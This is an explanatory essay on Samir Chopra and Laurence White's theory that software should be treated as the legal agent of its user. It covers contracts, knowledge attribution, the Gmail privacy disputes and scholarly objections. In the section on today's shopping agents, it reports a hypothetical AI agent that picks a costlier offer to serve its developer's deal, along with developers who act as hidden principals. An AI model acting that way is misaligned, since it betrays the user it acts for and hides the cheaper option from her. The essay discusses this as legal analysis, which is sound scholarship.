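# Samir Chopra's legal theory of artificial agents

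## Who is Samir Chopra, and what does his theory propose?

Samir Chopra is a philosopher and professor emeritus at Brooklyn College and the Graduate Center of the City University of New York (CUNY). He and the lawyer Laurence F. White wrote *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), which discusses the legal status of artificial agents, their term for programs and robots that act for people without step-by-step direction. Examples include a shopping site that sells books and a brokerage's automated trading system. Chopra and White propose that courts treat a sufficiently capable program as the legal agent of the person or company using it, much as courts already treat an employee who buys and sells for an employer. The program's contracts would then be the user's contracts, and what the program knows would count as the user's knowledge. They also argue that a program could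 one day be a legal person with its own rights and duties, but they do not call for that yet.

### The authors and the project

Chopra worked in programming and logic before he turned to law. He took a degree in mathematical statistics at Delhi University in 1987 and a master's in computer science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology in 1989, then wrote software for voice and data switches at AT&T's Bell Labs. In *Rethinking the Machine*, an interview in the CUNY faculty union's newspaper, Clarion, he recalled finding the routine dispiriting. He left to study the philosophy of science. Chopra's CV of March 2011 lists a CUNY doctorate in 2000, two years as a researcher in Sydney, a post in Brooklyn College's computer science department from 2002, and a transfer to philosophy in January 2010. Many of his early papers concern belief revision, the branch of logic that describes how a reasoner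 should change its beliefs in response to new information. His years of work on formal models of belief perhaps made it easier to move on to the question of what a company's software knows.

Chopra has since moved to philosophical counselling. The APPA, an association of philosophical practitioners, lists him as a certified counsellor, and his website is now mostly about that practice and his books on anxiety.

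When Chopra and White published their first joint paper in 2004, White worked at the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator. The publisher of *A Legal Theory* describes White as a lawyer and policymaker in technology law and financial markets regulation.

The book grew out of papers for computer scientists. Chopra's page *The Law of Artificial Agents* lists three, all from artificial intelligence conferences: one on personhood in 2004, one in 2005 on when a program's knowledge counts as its user's, and one in 2007 subtitled "Is Google Reading My Email?". A law journal article on contracts followed in 2009 and became the book's second chapter. The first chapter explains what agency means, the third covers knowledge, the fourth liability for harm, and the fifth personhood. The authors also began a chapter on automated decisions by government agencies but cut it.

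### Agents, principals and persons

When a shop owner employs a buyer, the owner is the principal, the person on whose behalf someone else acts, and the buyer is the agent. If the owner tells the buyer to order umbrellas from any supplier, up to $5,000 at a time, the buyer has *actual authority* to place those orders. The owner is bound by them and must pay, while the buyer ordinarily owes nothing. If the owner also introduces the buyer to suppliers as head of purchasing and never mentions the limit, a supplier who accepts an $8,000 order in good faith can still hold the owner to it, because the owner let the supplier believe that the buyer could place it. Lawyers call this *apparent authority*. Neither kind of authority would cover an order for something clearly unrelated to the shop's business.

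The owner and the buyer are also legal persons. In their 2004 paper *Artificial Agents*, Chopra and White define a legal person as the subject of legal rights and obligations, typically able to sue, be sued and hold property in its own name. A legal person need not be human, since companies are legal persons and so are ships in English admiralty law. Being human has not always been enough either, as American law once denied that status to slaves. If the shop is a company, it is a *dependent* legal person, which can use its legal capacities only through others, such as the buyer, while an *independent* legal person can act for itself.

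An agent need not be a legal person. Roman slaves were not legal persons, yet they made binding contracts for their masters. In Anglo-American law, children who cannot contract for themselves can contract on behalf of adults. Chopra and White base their proposal on this distinction between agents and persons.

Replace the buyer with a purchasing program, and suppose that one night it malfunctions and orders $500,000 worth of umbrellas from a supplier who has every reason to doubt that the owner would agree. Who bears the loss depends on the program's legal status:

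- **Tool.** The program is an instrument, like a telephone, so whatever it does is the owner's act. The owner owes the money, unless a court reads in some requirement of reasonableness, and may try to recover it from the program's designer.
- **Legal agent.** The order lies outside the program's actual and apparent authority, so the owner can disown it. The supplier cannot sue the program, which is not a person, but may have a product liability claim against the designer.
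- **Legal person.** The owner can disown the order here too, but the supplier can sue the program itself for exceeding its authority. That is worth something only if the program has assets.

Chopra and White recommend giving artificial agents legal agency without personhood. In 2004 they were more tentative and expected the treatment of programs as mere tools to survive "for some time on grounds of convenience and justice". By the time of their book, they wanted courts to change this treatment. In the blog post *Artificial Agents and the Law*, Chopra (2012) suggested that courts might already have grounds to treat programs as legal persons for contracting, but he advised against it because agency delivers the same outcomes with less change. Readers often missed this restraint, and the publisher added to the misunderstanding by describing Chopra and White as "arguing for the legal personhood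 of an artificial agent".

### The method

To call a program an agent, a court needs a way to describe what the program meant or knew. Chopra and White use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which explains a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals and asking what it would do if it acted on them. For example, people playing chess against a computer routinely predict its next move by supposing that it wants to protect its queen. The prediction can be correct whether or not anything inside the machine resembles wanting.

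In their 2004 paper, Chopra and White apply this to a dispute in which someone objects that a shopping site's program lacks the intellect to exchange promises. They answer that if the program emails the buyer the correct details and updates the seller's database, it has done everything a telephone clerk would have done, and more reliably. They argue that the ability to perform those acts is enough to credit the program with the relevant intentions, and they do not see how else a court could decide the matter.

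Courts already do something similar with entities that nobody thinks have a single mind. The Laboratorium's *Complex Systems and Law* (2012), a post by the law professor James Grimmelmann, compares software with companies, nations and mobs, whose behaviour emerges from many parts but which people discuss as single actors. Grimmelmann cites *Pompeii Estates v. Consolidated Edison*, in which a utility negligently cut off a customer's power and blamed its computer. The utility lost, as it would have if it had blamed a lineman. Grimmelmann extends the comparison to human beings, whose actions emerge from a neurological process that no court understands. The law still holds the person responsible, rather than a part of the brain. On this reading, Chopra and White are extending a habit courts already have. The approach remains current, and *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) devotes a section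 to the intentional stance as "a practical necessity".

The authors are also cautious about changing legal doctrine. In the book's introduction, which Chopra reprinted when he announced the *Concurring Opinions Online Symposium on A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, they stress "legal continuity". They work within the common law, which judges develop case by case, and look for the smallest extension of an existing rule that will cover the new facts.

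In an earlier post, also titled *Artificial Agents and the Law*, Chopra gave two reasons for changing legal doctrine. First, if the law has only persons and things, a self-directed robot belongs in the same category as a hammer, and the doctrine becomes less plausible as robots improve. Second, a change in doctrine can leave people better off. He thought that treating programs as legal agents would divide the risks of automated contracting more sensibly. He considered the case even stronger for privacy, where this treatment defeats what he calls the Google defense, the claim that no one's privacy suffers if only software reads the mail.

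The argument from results is stronger than the argument from strain. Legal categories often cover very different things without trouble. The rules on the sale of goods, for example, apply to both apples and aircraft. The differences between robots and hammers matter to a court only if treating them alike produces bad decisions, so the argument from strain is incomplete without the argument from results.

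### The 2012 symposium and the objections to the method

The book received its most concentrated public examination in February 2012, when Frank Pasquale, then a law professor at Seton Hall, organised an online symposium on the legal blog Concurring Opinions. More than a dozen scholars posted, and Chopra listed their contributions in *Report on Concurring Opinions Symposium on Artificial Agents*. Many focused on the chapter on personhood, and several others questioned the method. The blog ceased publication in 2018, according to a library note to Oman (2005), *Concurring Opinions (Contributing Author)*. The following account of the objections by Ryan Calo, Kenneth Anderson, A. J. Sutter, Harry Surden and Ian Kerr relies on the second part of Chopra's report, which sometimes reflects his own side in these arguments.

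By Chopra's account, Calo, a scholar of robotics law, took the intentional stance to be primitive anthropomorphism and claimed not to know whether an autonomous robot was like a hammer. Chopra called this a comprehensive misreading and asked whether NASA would send a hammer to explore Mars and whether hammers can drive. His examples illustrate the difference in ability, but they do not establish that it should matter in law, which was presumably what Calo doubted. The better reply to the charge of anthropomorphism is that someone who uses the intentional stance to predict and classify a program's behaviour makes no claim about its inner life.

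Chopra went beyond that modest version. Anderson, of American University, liked the book and asked whether the stance was merely a heuristic or part of a broader claim about intentionality, the capacity of a mind to have thoughts about things. Chopra said it was both. He wanted to give courts a working method, and he also wanted to use it to examine what people mean when they say that anyone, human or not, has beliefs. The legal proposals need only the method, so Chopra could have avoided some opponents by not defending the philosophical claim.

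Before reading Chopra's book, Patrick O'Donnell objected to its premise in Ratio Juris' *Legal Personhood for "Autonomous Artificial Agents"* (2012). He argued that concepts such as consciousness, intentionality and moral agency belong to human beings and, to a limited extent, to other animals, and cannot be extended to machines even as metaphors. He thought the extension tempted only people who already pictured the mind as a computer, with thoughts as data structures and thinking as running a program. He allowed that new technology may well call for new legal vocabulary, but said lawyers should not import it from psychology. Chopra answered that he refused to treat human intentionality and morality as "some sort of singularity in the natural order".

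That disagreement is about the nature of minds, and no court is likely to settle it. O'Donnell's ban on metaphor is harder to justify, because lawyers routinely speak of what a company knew or intended. A defender of the ban could reply that a company's knowledge is always ultimately some employee's knowledge, whereas a program may hold information that no human has seen. Chopra and White conceded part of this in 2004, when they noted that companies and ships show no intelligence of their own but have human owners or representatives who do. The comparison with companies therefore shows that courts can use mental terms for something that is not human, but it leaves open whether they can do so when no human has the knowledge or intention in question.

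Sutter, a regular commenter on the blog, criticised the book's philosophy, rhetoric and methodology. Chopra enjoyed the exchange and used it to explain his assumptions, though his summary does not describe Sutter's arguments in detail.

Surden, of the University of Colorado, noted that some researchers try to reproduce human thinking by human methods, while others seek the same results by quite different techniques, and thought the legal response might depend on which group had succeeded. Chopra accepted the distinction but added that people esteem human thought partly because they don't know how it works. Under the intentional stance, a program's internal method should not matter so long as it behaves correctly, though it may matter indirectly. In the 2004 paper, Chopra and White compare a well-functioning program to a good employee, who uses judgement but stays within known limits, and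 they accept that their contract theories weaken when a program acts erratically. A program that reaches human results by nonhuman methods may also fail in ways that no employer would think to guard against.

Kerr, of the University of Ottawa, thought the book was too cautious and relied too heavily on old legal categories, when artificial agents might need an entirely new legal framework. Kerr had already weighed agency law and slavery as analogies for electronic contracting in a study for the Uniform Law Conference of Canada, according to the Canadian legal site Slaw. Yet Kerr also believed that the gradual development of the common law was the best way to proceed. Chopra responded to this point by saying that the two of them agreed, since the book was only a first step towards a fuller theory.

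*The Next Time He Runs for President* (2012), a post on the blog Law of Robots from outside the symposium, challenged the common-law route more sharply. It predicted that judges would produce piecemeal and conflicting rulings until a legislature had to resolve them, and urged lawmakers to act first. Chopra and White partly agree. They wrote in 2004 that personhood would probably have to come from a legislature, perhaps through a register like the one for companies. They look to judges for the smaller step of treating programs as agents, though Chopra admitted during the symposium that even this would take "some creative stretching" of agency doctrine.

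How far existing law must stretch to cover artificial agents depends on the particular rule, and midway through the symposium Chopra complained that nobody had yet tested the book on particular rules. Two scholars then did so. Deborah DeMott of Duke, an authority on agency law, doubted that the doctrine fitted programs exactly, and Andrea Matwyshyn addressed the detailed argument about contracts.

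## Can a program make a contract that binds its user?

A contract needs two parties who agree on its terms and intend to be bound by them. In their 2004 paper, Chopra and White describe the contracting problem, which consists of three difficulties that arise when a program does the buying or selling. The program cannot be a party to the contract because it is not a legal person. Its user may not know the terms, because the program settled them. And someone who does not know about a particular contract can hardly have intended to enter it.

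Few people doubt that a contract made by a program should usually bind its user. People disagree about why, and the reason matters because it also determines the exceptions.

### Five solutions

The simplest solution is the mere-tool view, under which even the program's mistakes count as the user's own acts. Chopra and White point out that this is stricter than the rule for human agents, since an employer can sometimes disown an employee's unauthorised purchase.

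Another solution relies on the *unilateral offer*, an offer to the whole world that anyone can accept by meeting its conditions, such as one made by the organiser of a competition. On this theory, whoever runs a program offers to honour the contracts made through it, and a customer accepts by dealing with the program. This works well for a website where the owner has fixed the prices, as on a vending machine. Some earlier writers thought the theory failed once a program could set terms itself, because the owner could not have intended each contract.

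Under the *objective theory* of intention, which dominates American contract law, a court asks what the other party could reasonably believe and ignores what the user privately intended. The same writers objected that people can't assent to contracts they don't know about and can't predict.

Chopra and White answer both objections by distinguishing autonomous behaviour from erratic behaviour. An autonomous program acts without its user knowing about the particular deal, but it can still keep within clear limits. The unilateral offer and the objective theory can both cover its contracts. Neither covers them when the program behaves erratically, because a reasonable person would not conclude that the user had agreed to the terms merely by running it.

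Chopra and White use the word "unpredictable" alongside "erratic", but a shopping program may make a choice that its user would never have predicted and that still looks normal to the shop. Both theories depend on what the other party could reasonably believe, so a program is erratic in the relevant sense only if the shop could notice that something is wrong.

Chopra and White doubt that either theory should determine whose contract it is, because agency law already determines this for human agents. Their fourth solution therefore treats the program as the user's legal agent. The program's authority covers the contracts it has both the permission and the means to make.

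The last solution, legal personhood, would also let the other party sue the program for exceeding its authority. Chopra and White consider this a small gain, since lawyers seldom rely on such claims. It is also unclear where the program's assets would come from, or whether many communicating copies of one program would be one person or several. A public register might help identify programs, but it could cost more than it saved.

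### A $5,000 order

Suppose Dana tells a shopping program to buy an office chair for no more than $500, and it places a $5,000 order. In one version, it buys a single designer chair from a shop that has no reason to suspect a mistake. In another, it buys ten $500 chairs within a minute for delivery to Dana's one-room flat, and any attentive shop would have questioned the order. The table applies the five solutions to both versions.

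| Solution | One $5,000 chair | Ten chairs for one room | Whom the losing party can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere tool | Dana pays | Dana pays, unless the court adds a requirement of reasonableness | Dana may sue the program's designer |
| Unilateral offer | Dana pays | The shop bears the loss | Either may try to sue the designer; the shop has no contract claim against Dana over the ten chairs |
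| Objective theory | Dana pays | The shop bears the loss | As for the unilateral offer |
| Legal agent | Dana pays if she led the shop to believe that the program could spend that much; otherwise the shop bears the loss | The shop bears the loss | If the shop loses, it may sue the designer, but not Dana or the program |
| Legal person | As for the legal agent | The shop bears the loss | If the shop loses, it can sue the program, which might sue its designer |

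The claims against designers are weaker than they look, because product liability law mostly compensates people for injury and damaged property, and software contracts often limit what a customer can recover.

Dana has to pay for the ten chairs only under the mere-tool view. The single chair is a harder case, and under agency law a court would look at what Dana did. If she linked the program to her account at the shop, saved a card and mentioned no limit, the court could find that the program had apparent authority. If the program found a shop she had never dealt with, the shop would have a much weaker argument for apparent authority. Agency law would then protect Dana and leave the loss with a shop that had done nothing wrong.

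Roman law dealt with a similar difficulty by requiring public notice. In *Contracts*, a chapter of a book on the law of robots, Pagallo (2013) quotes the rules for masters who did not want customers to make contracts with the slaves running their shops. The master had to post a notice outside the shop, in plain letters and in a language suited to the place. If rain washed the notice away, the master was liable. A program could similarly provide its spending limit in a form that a shop's software checks before accepting an order.

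### Which mistakes should the user pay for?

In 2004 Chopra and White left this question to the economics of law and expected the view that programs are mere tools to survive for some time. In their 2009 article, they concluded that "a limited form of legal agency" was the most satisfying solution. They argued that programs were becoming more autonomous and that agency would give the people and companies using them better protection from liability.

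The 2011 book develops the economic argument, which Pagallo quotes at length. Chopra and White want each loss to fall on the *least-cost avoider*, the party who could have prevented it most cheaply. They distinguish three kinds of error:

- **Specification error.** The user's instructions allow a contract that the user does not want. Dana might type a limit of $5,000 when she meant $500.
- **Induction error.** A program with some discretion draws the wrong lesson from contracts its user accepted. It might infer from Dana's last few purchases that she always wants the most expensive model.
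- **Malfunction error.** The software or hardware fails, for example by moving a decimal point.

Chopra and White first consider a company that runs its own shopping site. If bad instructions or a bad inference make a book very cheap, customers may take the price for a "loss leader", a bargain meant to attract them. The company is better placed to catch the error, so it should normally bear the loss. But if a malfunction sets the price, other signs may make it obvious to the customer that the price is wrong. The customer can then avoid the loss more easily than the company can, by not buying.

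Under Chopra's theory, a person who uses a program run by someone else, such as eBay's automatic bidding system, should still answer for specification errors. The operator should normally answer for induction errors, because it controls the program's design and operation. It is often fairest for the other party to the sale to bear the risk of malfunction. The mere-tool view, by contrast, makes the user primarily liable for all three.

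This is a good argument against the strictest form of the mere-tool view, but it is a weaker argument for replacing that view with agency. Contract law already has rules on mistake, and Pagallo thinks a user should be able to escape a contract if the other side must have known that the program had made a basic error. A court could apply those rules and still call the program a tool. Agency also does not automatically move the cost of an induction error to the operator. If Dana gave the program discretion and it used that discretion badly, she still owes the shop and needs a separate claim against the operator.

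The argument also assumes that someone at the shop can notice a malfunction. If the shop's own software accepts the order, nobody may notice the mistake until the ten chairs are on a van. The least-cost avoider may then be whichever company could most easily have added an automatic check. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and Emergent Liability Issues in LLM-Based Agentic Systems*, apply least-cost reasoning to AI providers and their users, so their analysis at least includes the companies that can build such checks.

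Andrea Matwyshyn criticized this chapter at the 2012 symposium. Chopra acknowledged the force of her criticism and replied by expanding on the economic incentives for treating a program as distinct from the people who make or deploy it. His account of the exchange does not set out her individual points. His reply shows how much the proposal depends on economics, since separating the program from its user is worthwhile only if it allocates losses better than existing contract law would.

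### Can a program agree to be an agent?

Even if agency allocates losses well, a program may not qualify as an agent. One objection is that a program has no legal power to consent because it is not a person. Chopra and White reply with the example of the Roman slaves who made contracts for their masters.

The slave example shows that a legal system can let a non-person bind someone else, but not that a program can agree to act for anyone. A slave could understand an instruction, whether or not he was free to refuse it. Gabison and Xian raise a modern version of this objection, arguing that agency requires the agent's agreement and that agents built on language models cannot properly give it.

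A related objection is that some legal systems require a contract between agent and principal, which a program cannot make in its own name. Chopra and White answer that Anglo-American law requires only that the principal be willing to let the agent bind him. For systems that require a contract, they suggest considering legal personhood for programs or adopting the Anglo-American rule. Pagallo names France and Italy as countries where an agent must have legal personality.

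One part of the objection about mental capacity is that programs cannot exchange promises, which Chopra and White answer with the intentional stance. The other is that an agent must be of sound mind, so even a child acting for an adult must understand the nature of the act. Chopra and White accept that courts would have to adapt this rule for programs without humanlike intelligence.

The greatest doctrinal obstacle, the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, appeared in 2006, two years after their paper. The Restatement summarizes American common law and often influences judges, though it does not bind them. As Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, it requires that agent and principal both be persons, and that the agent show assent to acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Under an official comment, computer programs cannot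 fill either role and are instruments of the people who use them.

The Restatement therefore rejects agency without personhood, the combination that Chopra and White recommend. Their answer about contracts is also incomplete under the Restatement, which requires the agent's assent as well as the principal's willingness.

The comment leaves some room for change because it describes the position of programs "at present". Powell argues that the comment was meant for automated programs that follow fixed instructions, rather than autonomous systems that respond to unexpected events. He would recognise autonomous systems as persons for the purposes of agency law. Chopra and White would instead drop the requirement that an agent be a person. This avoids creating a new kind of person but requires courts to depart from the Restatement's definition.

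This background helps explain the symposium response of Deborah DeMott, who had been the Restatement's reporter, the scholar responsible for drafting it. By Chopra's account, she called the attempt to apply agency doctrine "lively and ingenious" but disagreed about how closely it fitted. He defended the fit, and thought she did not find the idea completely off base. A looser fit might be enough for judges who want to borrow particular rules about authority, but it is less satisfactory for the theory that a program can literally be a legal agent.

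In *Algorithmic Contracts*, Scholz (2017) takes a middle position, proposing that courts treat some algorithms as "constructive agents" when they form contracts. In law, "constructive" usually means that a court treats something as true for a particular purpose, whether or not it is literally true. Courts could then apply the rules on authority without deciding whether the algorithm had consented. Scholz limits this to algorithms whose role is comparable to a human agent's, so a simple checkout page would presumably remain a tool.

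### What legislators did

Legislators mostly avoided these questions by writing rules for "electronic agents" that do not make them agents in the legal sense. The American federal E-SIGN statute, which Pagallo quotes, bars challenges to a contract based solely on an electronic agent's involvement in forming it. The rule applies only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The statute therefore removes the objection that no human took part, but it leaves open when a program's act counts as a particular person's.

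The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a proposed uniform state law, filled that gap by binding a person who chooses to use an electronic agent "even if no individual was aware or reviewed the agent's operations". Under this wording, Dana would find it hard to get out of the $5,000 order. But only two American states enacted the law.

A United Nations working group on electronic contracts rejected agency more directly, saying that general principles of agency law could not apply to computer systems, including principles that limit liability for an agent's faulty behaviour. It reasoned that a tool "has no independent volition of its own", so the person on whose behalf a computer was programmed should ultimately be responsible for its messages. Chopra and White want to keep the limits on liability that the working group excluded.

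Recent authorities often still describe programs as tools. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a language model that an Indian government department uses to deal with citizens. The model cannot consent to an agency relationship, but the department configured it, gave it credentials and presented it as acting for the department. A court would probably call the model the department's instrument and hold the department to what the model did. These facts closely resemble those that establish apparent authority, so a court could reach much of Chopra and White's result without adopting their classification.

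Chopra and White's contracts chapter discusses two cases about bots that gathered data from other companies' websites, *Register v. Verio* and *eBay v. Bidder's Edge*. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, treated an AI assistant as a tool in a similar dispute, lifting an order that had kept the AI company Perplexity's Comet assistant off Amazon. According to the blogger Goryachev, the court held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers for the purposes of a 1986 hacking law. Internet Cases, a lawyer's blog, quotes the court as saying that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently".

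The ruling shows that the mere-tool view has lasted longer than Chopra and White hoped, even for software that can navigate a shop. It does not settle who owes money when an assistant buys the wrong thing. The court's remark about independence may make the precedent easier to distinguish in cases involving more autonomous programs.

### Agency law and today's shopping agents

Consumers can now let software make purchases that once needed their approval at each step. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes "transactional agents" that compare prices, check reviews and pay within a customer's budget. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make purchases through accounts their users connect.

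These products have renewed interest in agency law, though scholars now often use it for a different purpose. Chopra and White mainly wanted to know when a program's contract binds its user. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) is more concerned with keeping the program faithful to the user. He combines agency law with the economic theory of principal-agent problems, which studies what goes wrong when one party relies on another who knows more or wants something different. In a 2025 version of the paper, he called Chopra and White's book "the most comprehensive treatment" in the earlier legal literature.

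Kolt thinks that this framework identifies the dangers well but that its usual remedies may not work. Employers manage human agents by offering incentives, monitoring their work and enforcing their duties. A bonus doesn't motivate a shopping program, and the program may complete many transactions before anyone checks one. If the program is not a legal person, its user cannot sue it either.

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) use the law to find problems and then look to computer science for solutions. In the 2025 version, they explicitly reject applying agency law directly to AI agents. They treat the law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", so a rule about authority, for example, becomes a requirement for engineers to build in. They warn in a footnote that importing the legal idea of an agent may help people who want to argue that software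 is conscious or generally intelligent. Chopra and White would answer that legal agency implies neither, but the warning is reasonable because readers often mistook their proposal for a call for personhood.

Desai and Riedl find that computer science has paid too little attention to loyalty and conflicts of interest. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The program finds it for $425 and for $450, and chooses the $450 offer because the company behind the program has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer, and the rules about authority do not help the user because the purchase is within the budget.

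The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes how a developer can steer a shopping agent towards retailers that share revenue with it, through instructions the user never sees. The developer is then acting as a second, hidden principal, which does not fit the simple delegation from principal to agent that agency law assumes. In the Network Law Review, Stocker and Lehr use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims may influence a user's program.

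Hidden principals are a serious problem for Chopra and White's proposal, because the proposal makes the user responsible for the program's authorised contracts without giving her an agent she can hold to account. A court could instead treat the company that runs the program as the user's agent, and the program as the company's instrument. The company is already a legal person, as the Restatement requires, so it can agree to act for her, owe her loyalty and pay damages. But a court would still need evidence that the company had agreed to the role, and many companies would probably disclaim it in their terms of service.

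## Is a company answerable for what its program knows and for the harm it does?

A company that refuses to be its customers' agent can still learn a great deal about them through its software. A shopping site's databases hold addresses and purchases that no employee has looked at. Whether the company *knows* these things can decide a case, because many legal duties depend on what someone knew or learned. In *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals*, Chopra and White (2005) ask separately when an artificial agent knows something and when its principal counts as knowing it too.

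### When a program knows something

Chopra and White begin their answer with everyday speech, from which they conclude that people credit one another with knowledge when the information is easy to reach and use. Someone asked whether they know the time will say yes while reaching for their phone to check, an example Chopra and White borrow from the philosopher Andy Clark. People also say they know a friend's telephone number when it is stored only in their phone.

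Chopra, in *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information*, gives the definition that the book builds on this idea. An artificial agent counts as knowing a proposition when all four of these conditions hold, and not otherwise:

1. The proposition is true.
2. The agent can readily get at the information in it.
3. The agent can use that information to do its job.
4. The agent gained this access through a reliable cognitive process.

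On this definition, Amazon knows a customer's shipping address if the address is correct, the website's program can find it without an impossibly long search, and the program can use it to send the customer books. The code that processed the customer's form must also have been reasonably free of bugs, so that the address did not end up in the database by accident. This fourth condition comes from reliabilism, the philosophical view that knowledge must come from a dependable process.

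Chopra compares the definition with Georges Dreyfus's account of Tibetan monks, who memorise scriptures because knowing where to find a passage is not enough. The comparison fits the third condition, on use, but it fits the phone example poorly, because a monk who had to reach for the book would fail Dreyfus's test.

Ready access is a matter of degree. Information can be physically remote, like a record on a tape in a warehouse, or computationally remote, like a fact that a program could derive only by comparing millions of records. Chopra accepts that what counts as knowledge will vary with how strict the standard is for each kind of remoteness, so a court would have to set the standard.

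The fourth condition could also reward companies for bad software. If a company's program garbles customers' reports that a heater catches fire, the program doesn't know about the danger, so there is no knowledge to attribute to the company. A court would then have to rely on what the company *should* have known, a common test in negligence.

### How the company comes to know it

Agency law generally treats what an agent learns in the course of its work as known to its principal. For example, if a hospital's doctor knows that a patient is ill and does nothing, the hospital may be liable for knowing negligence. Chopra and White would apply the same rule to programs, so a company could be treated as knowing something that no human in the company knows.

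The rule has limits. *Artificial Agents, Knowledge Attribution, and Privacy Violations*, in which Chopra reprints a passage of the book, notes that a duty of confidentiality can stop an agent's knowledge from passing to the principal. Medical privacy rules can also prevent a court from pooling what different parts of a company know. These limits probably matter more for software than for staff, since one database may serve departments that must not share information.

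### The Google defense

When Google launched Gmail in 2004, a program scanned users' emails to choose which advertisements to show them. Grand Text Auto's *No Worries, It's Just Processing* (2004) quotes the company's reassurance: "It's not that Google is peeking… It's computers doing processing." Chopra named the Google defense after claims like this, but he traces the defense to before Gmail.

In 1995, after hackers routed attacks through Harvard University's email system, federal prosecutors obtained a wiretap order and used programs to inspect all the email on its network. The US attorney said that this had not violated users' privacy because programs had done the scanning. The prosecutors, unlike Google, had a court order, so the legality of their search did not depend on that argument alone. In 2013, the National Security Agency (NSA) gave Americans a similar assurance about its mass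 surveillance.

Some lawyers have stated the defense as a general principle. Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, quotes Judge Richard Posner's claim that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". Müller replies that if the machine understands what it analyses, it has breached privacy just as a human reader would, and if it doesn't, a human must complete the analysis and that person breaches privacy instead.

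The second half of the dilemma is open to challenge, because a program may act on data that neither it nor any human understands. Chopra and White's approach covers that case. In their 2007 conference paper, *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?*, they argue that what matters is what the program is "both able and empowered to do with that information", not whether only a program had access to it. They also predicted that as programs became better at extracting meaning from language, courts would become more likely to attribute knowledge of users' personal information to the companies running the programs.

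Chopra brought the argument to a wider audience in May 2014 with *Computer Programs Are People, Too*, an article in The Nation. He describes a credit card company whose program detects a "high-risk pattern" in a customer's purchases, blocks the card and sends a polite email. No human at the company takes part, yet the customer can no longer buy things online.

The essay then turns to the US Wiretap Act, which makes it a crime to intercept electronic communications intentionally and to use or disclose their contents. Chopra argues that Gmail's advertising program intercepts each email by scanning it. In his view, the program is Google's legal agent, so its knowledge of the contents becomes Google's. He concludes that when Google uses the contents to sell advertising, it knows that it obtained them illegally. He makes a similar argument about internet providers that inspect their customers'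 traffic, and compares them to a post office that opens people's credit card bills and then leaves shop coupons in their mailboxes.

The third step is weaker than the others. A program that scans an email may know what the email contains, but nothing in Chopra's definition suggests that it knows the scanning is illegal. That knowledge would have to come from Google's staff, who know what the program does whether the law calls it an agent or a tool.

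In *Programs as Agents, Persons, or just Programs?*, Chopra (2014) quotes at length a different objection from a friend he calls JW. American law treats a sniff by a police dog as less intrusive than a search by an officer, and JW thought most people rightly feel the same way about Gmail. On this view, people are bothered by what the dog's handler learns. JW was not sure it would matter if a dog sniffed around JW's house and raised the alarm with no officer there to interpret it.

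Chopra answered with two imagined cases. In the first, a robotic dog detects cocaine on a bag and sends the bag owner's photograph to a facial recognition system, and other programs then close the owner's bank accounts and immobilise their car. In the second, a program intercepts an email in which Chopra sends his wife photographs of their toddler in the bath, classifies him as a sex offender and displays his picture in Times Square.

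These examples show that a program can hurt someone without telling a human anything. They do not show that reading alone is harmful, which was JW's point, and Chopra had conceded in The Nation that data a machine merely reads and stores is not a problem. His better argument is that safeguards need to apply "upstream", before a program with the power to act gets the data. The Times Square example also shows a gap in the knowledge analysis. The program is wrong about him, so by the first condition it doesn't *know* that he is a sex offender. Attributing the program's knowledge to the company would make the company answerable for having read the email, but the false conclusion causes most of the harm, and another area of law, such as defamation, would have to address that.

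### Does the argument need legal agency?

JW also asked whether the change in legal status was necessary. Chopra replied that legal personhood was not, despite the essay's title, and that "plain old legal agency" would be enough. But the essay itself suggests that even agency may be unnecessary. Chopra writes there that if the law treated programs' actions as those of the companies and governments deploying them, it would be clear that they were breaking existing privacy laws. A court can do that under the mere-tool view, just as it can find that someone who used a machine to open other people's letters opened them.

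Agency adds more when a law depends on knowledge. In 2004 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, complained that Gmail violated section 631(a) of California's penal code, which covers "reading or attempting to read or learning the contents or meaning" of a message. If a court regards Gmail's scanner as a tool, like a letter-opener, it needs some other reason to find that Google learned the contents of the emails. It could hold that a company knows what is in its own records. This would be a smaller change than making the program an agent, but would need limits much like Chopra and White's condition of ready access. Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, report a broader argument that only legal agency can bind principals to what their electronic agents do. Privacy is a poor example for that argument because there are other ways to hold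 the company liable.

Treating a program as a legal agent might help a company that has invaded someone's privacy. In contract disputes, Chopra and White value agency partly because it lets users deny responsibility for what a program does outside its authority. A company could try the same argument about a scanner that read more than it was authorized to. The argument would be harder to make if the law treated the scanner as just the company's tool.

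EU privacy law avoids much of the difficulty because, as the book acknowledges, it applies whenever someone processes personal data, whether or not anyone learns anything. A legislature that wants to defeat the Google defense can therefore regulate processing without deciding the legal status of programs.

American courts have also made progress without Chopra's theory. In September 2013, eight months before his essay, Judge Lucy Koh of the federal court in San Jose refused to dismiss a Wiretap Act claim against Google over Gmail. Google relied on an exception for interceptions in the ordinary course of a provider's business. Koh held that this narrow exception covered scanning that helps to deliver messages or is incidental to delivering them, but not scanning for advertising. This distinction answers the worry that Chopra's reading of the Act would also outlaw spam filters. Koh later refused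 to let users sue as a class, and the case ended without a final ruling on whether the scanning was illegal.

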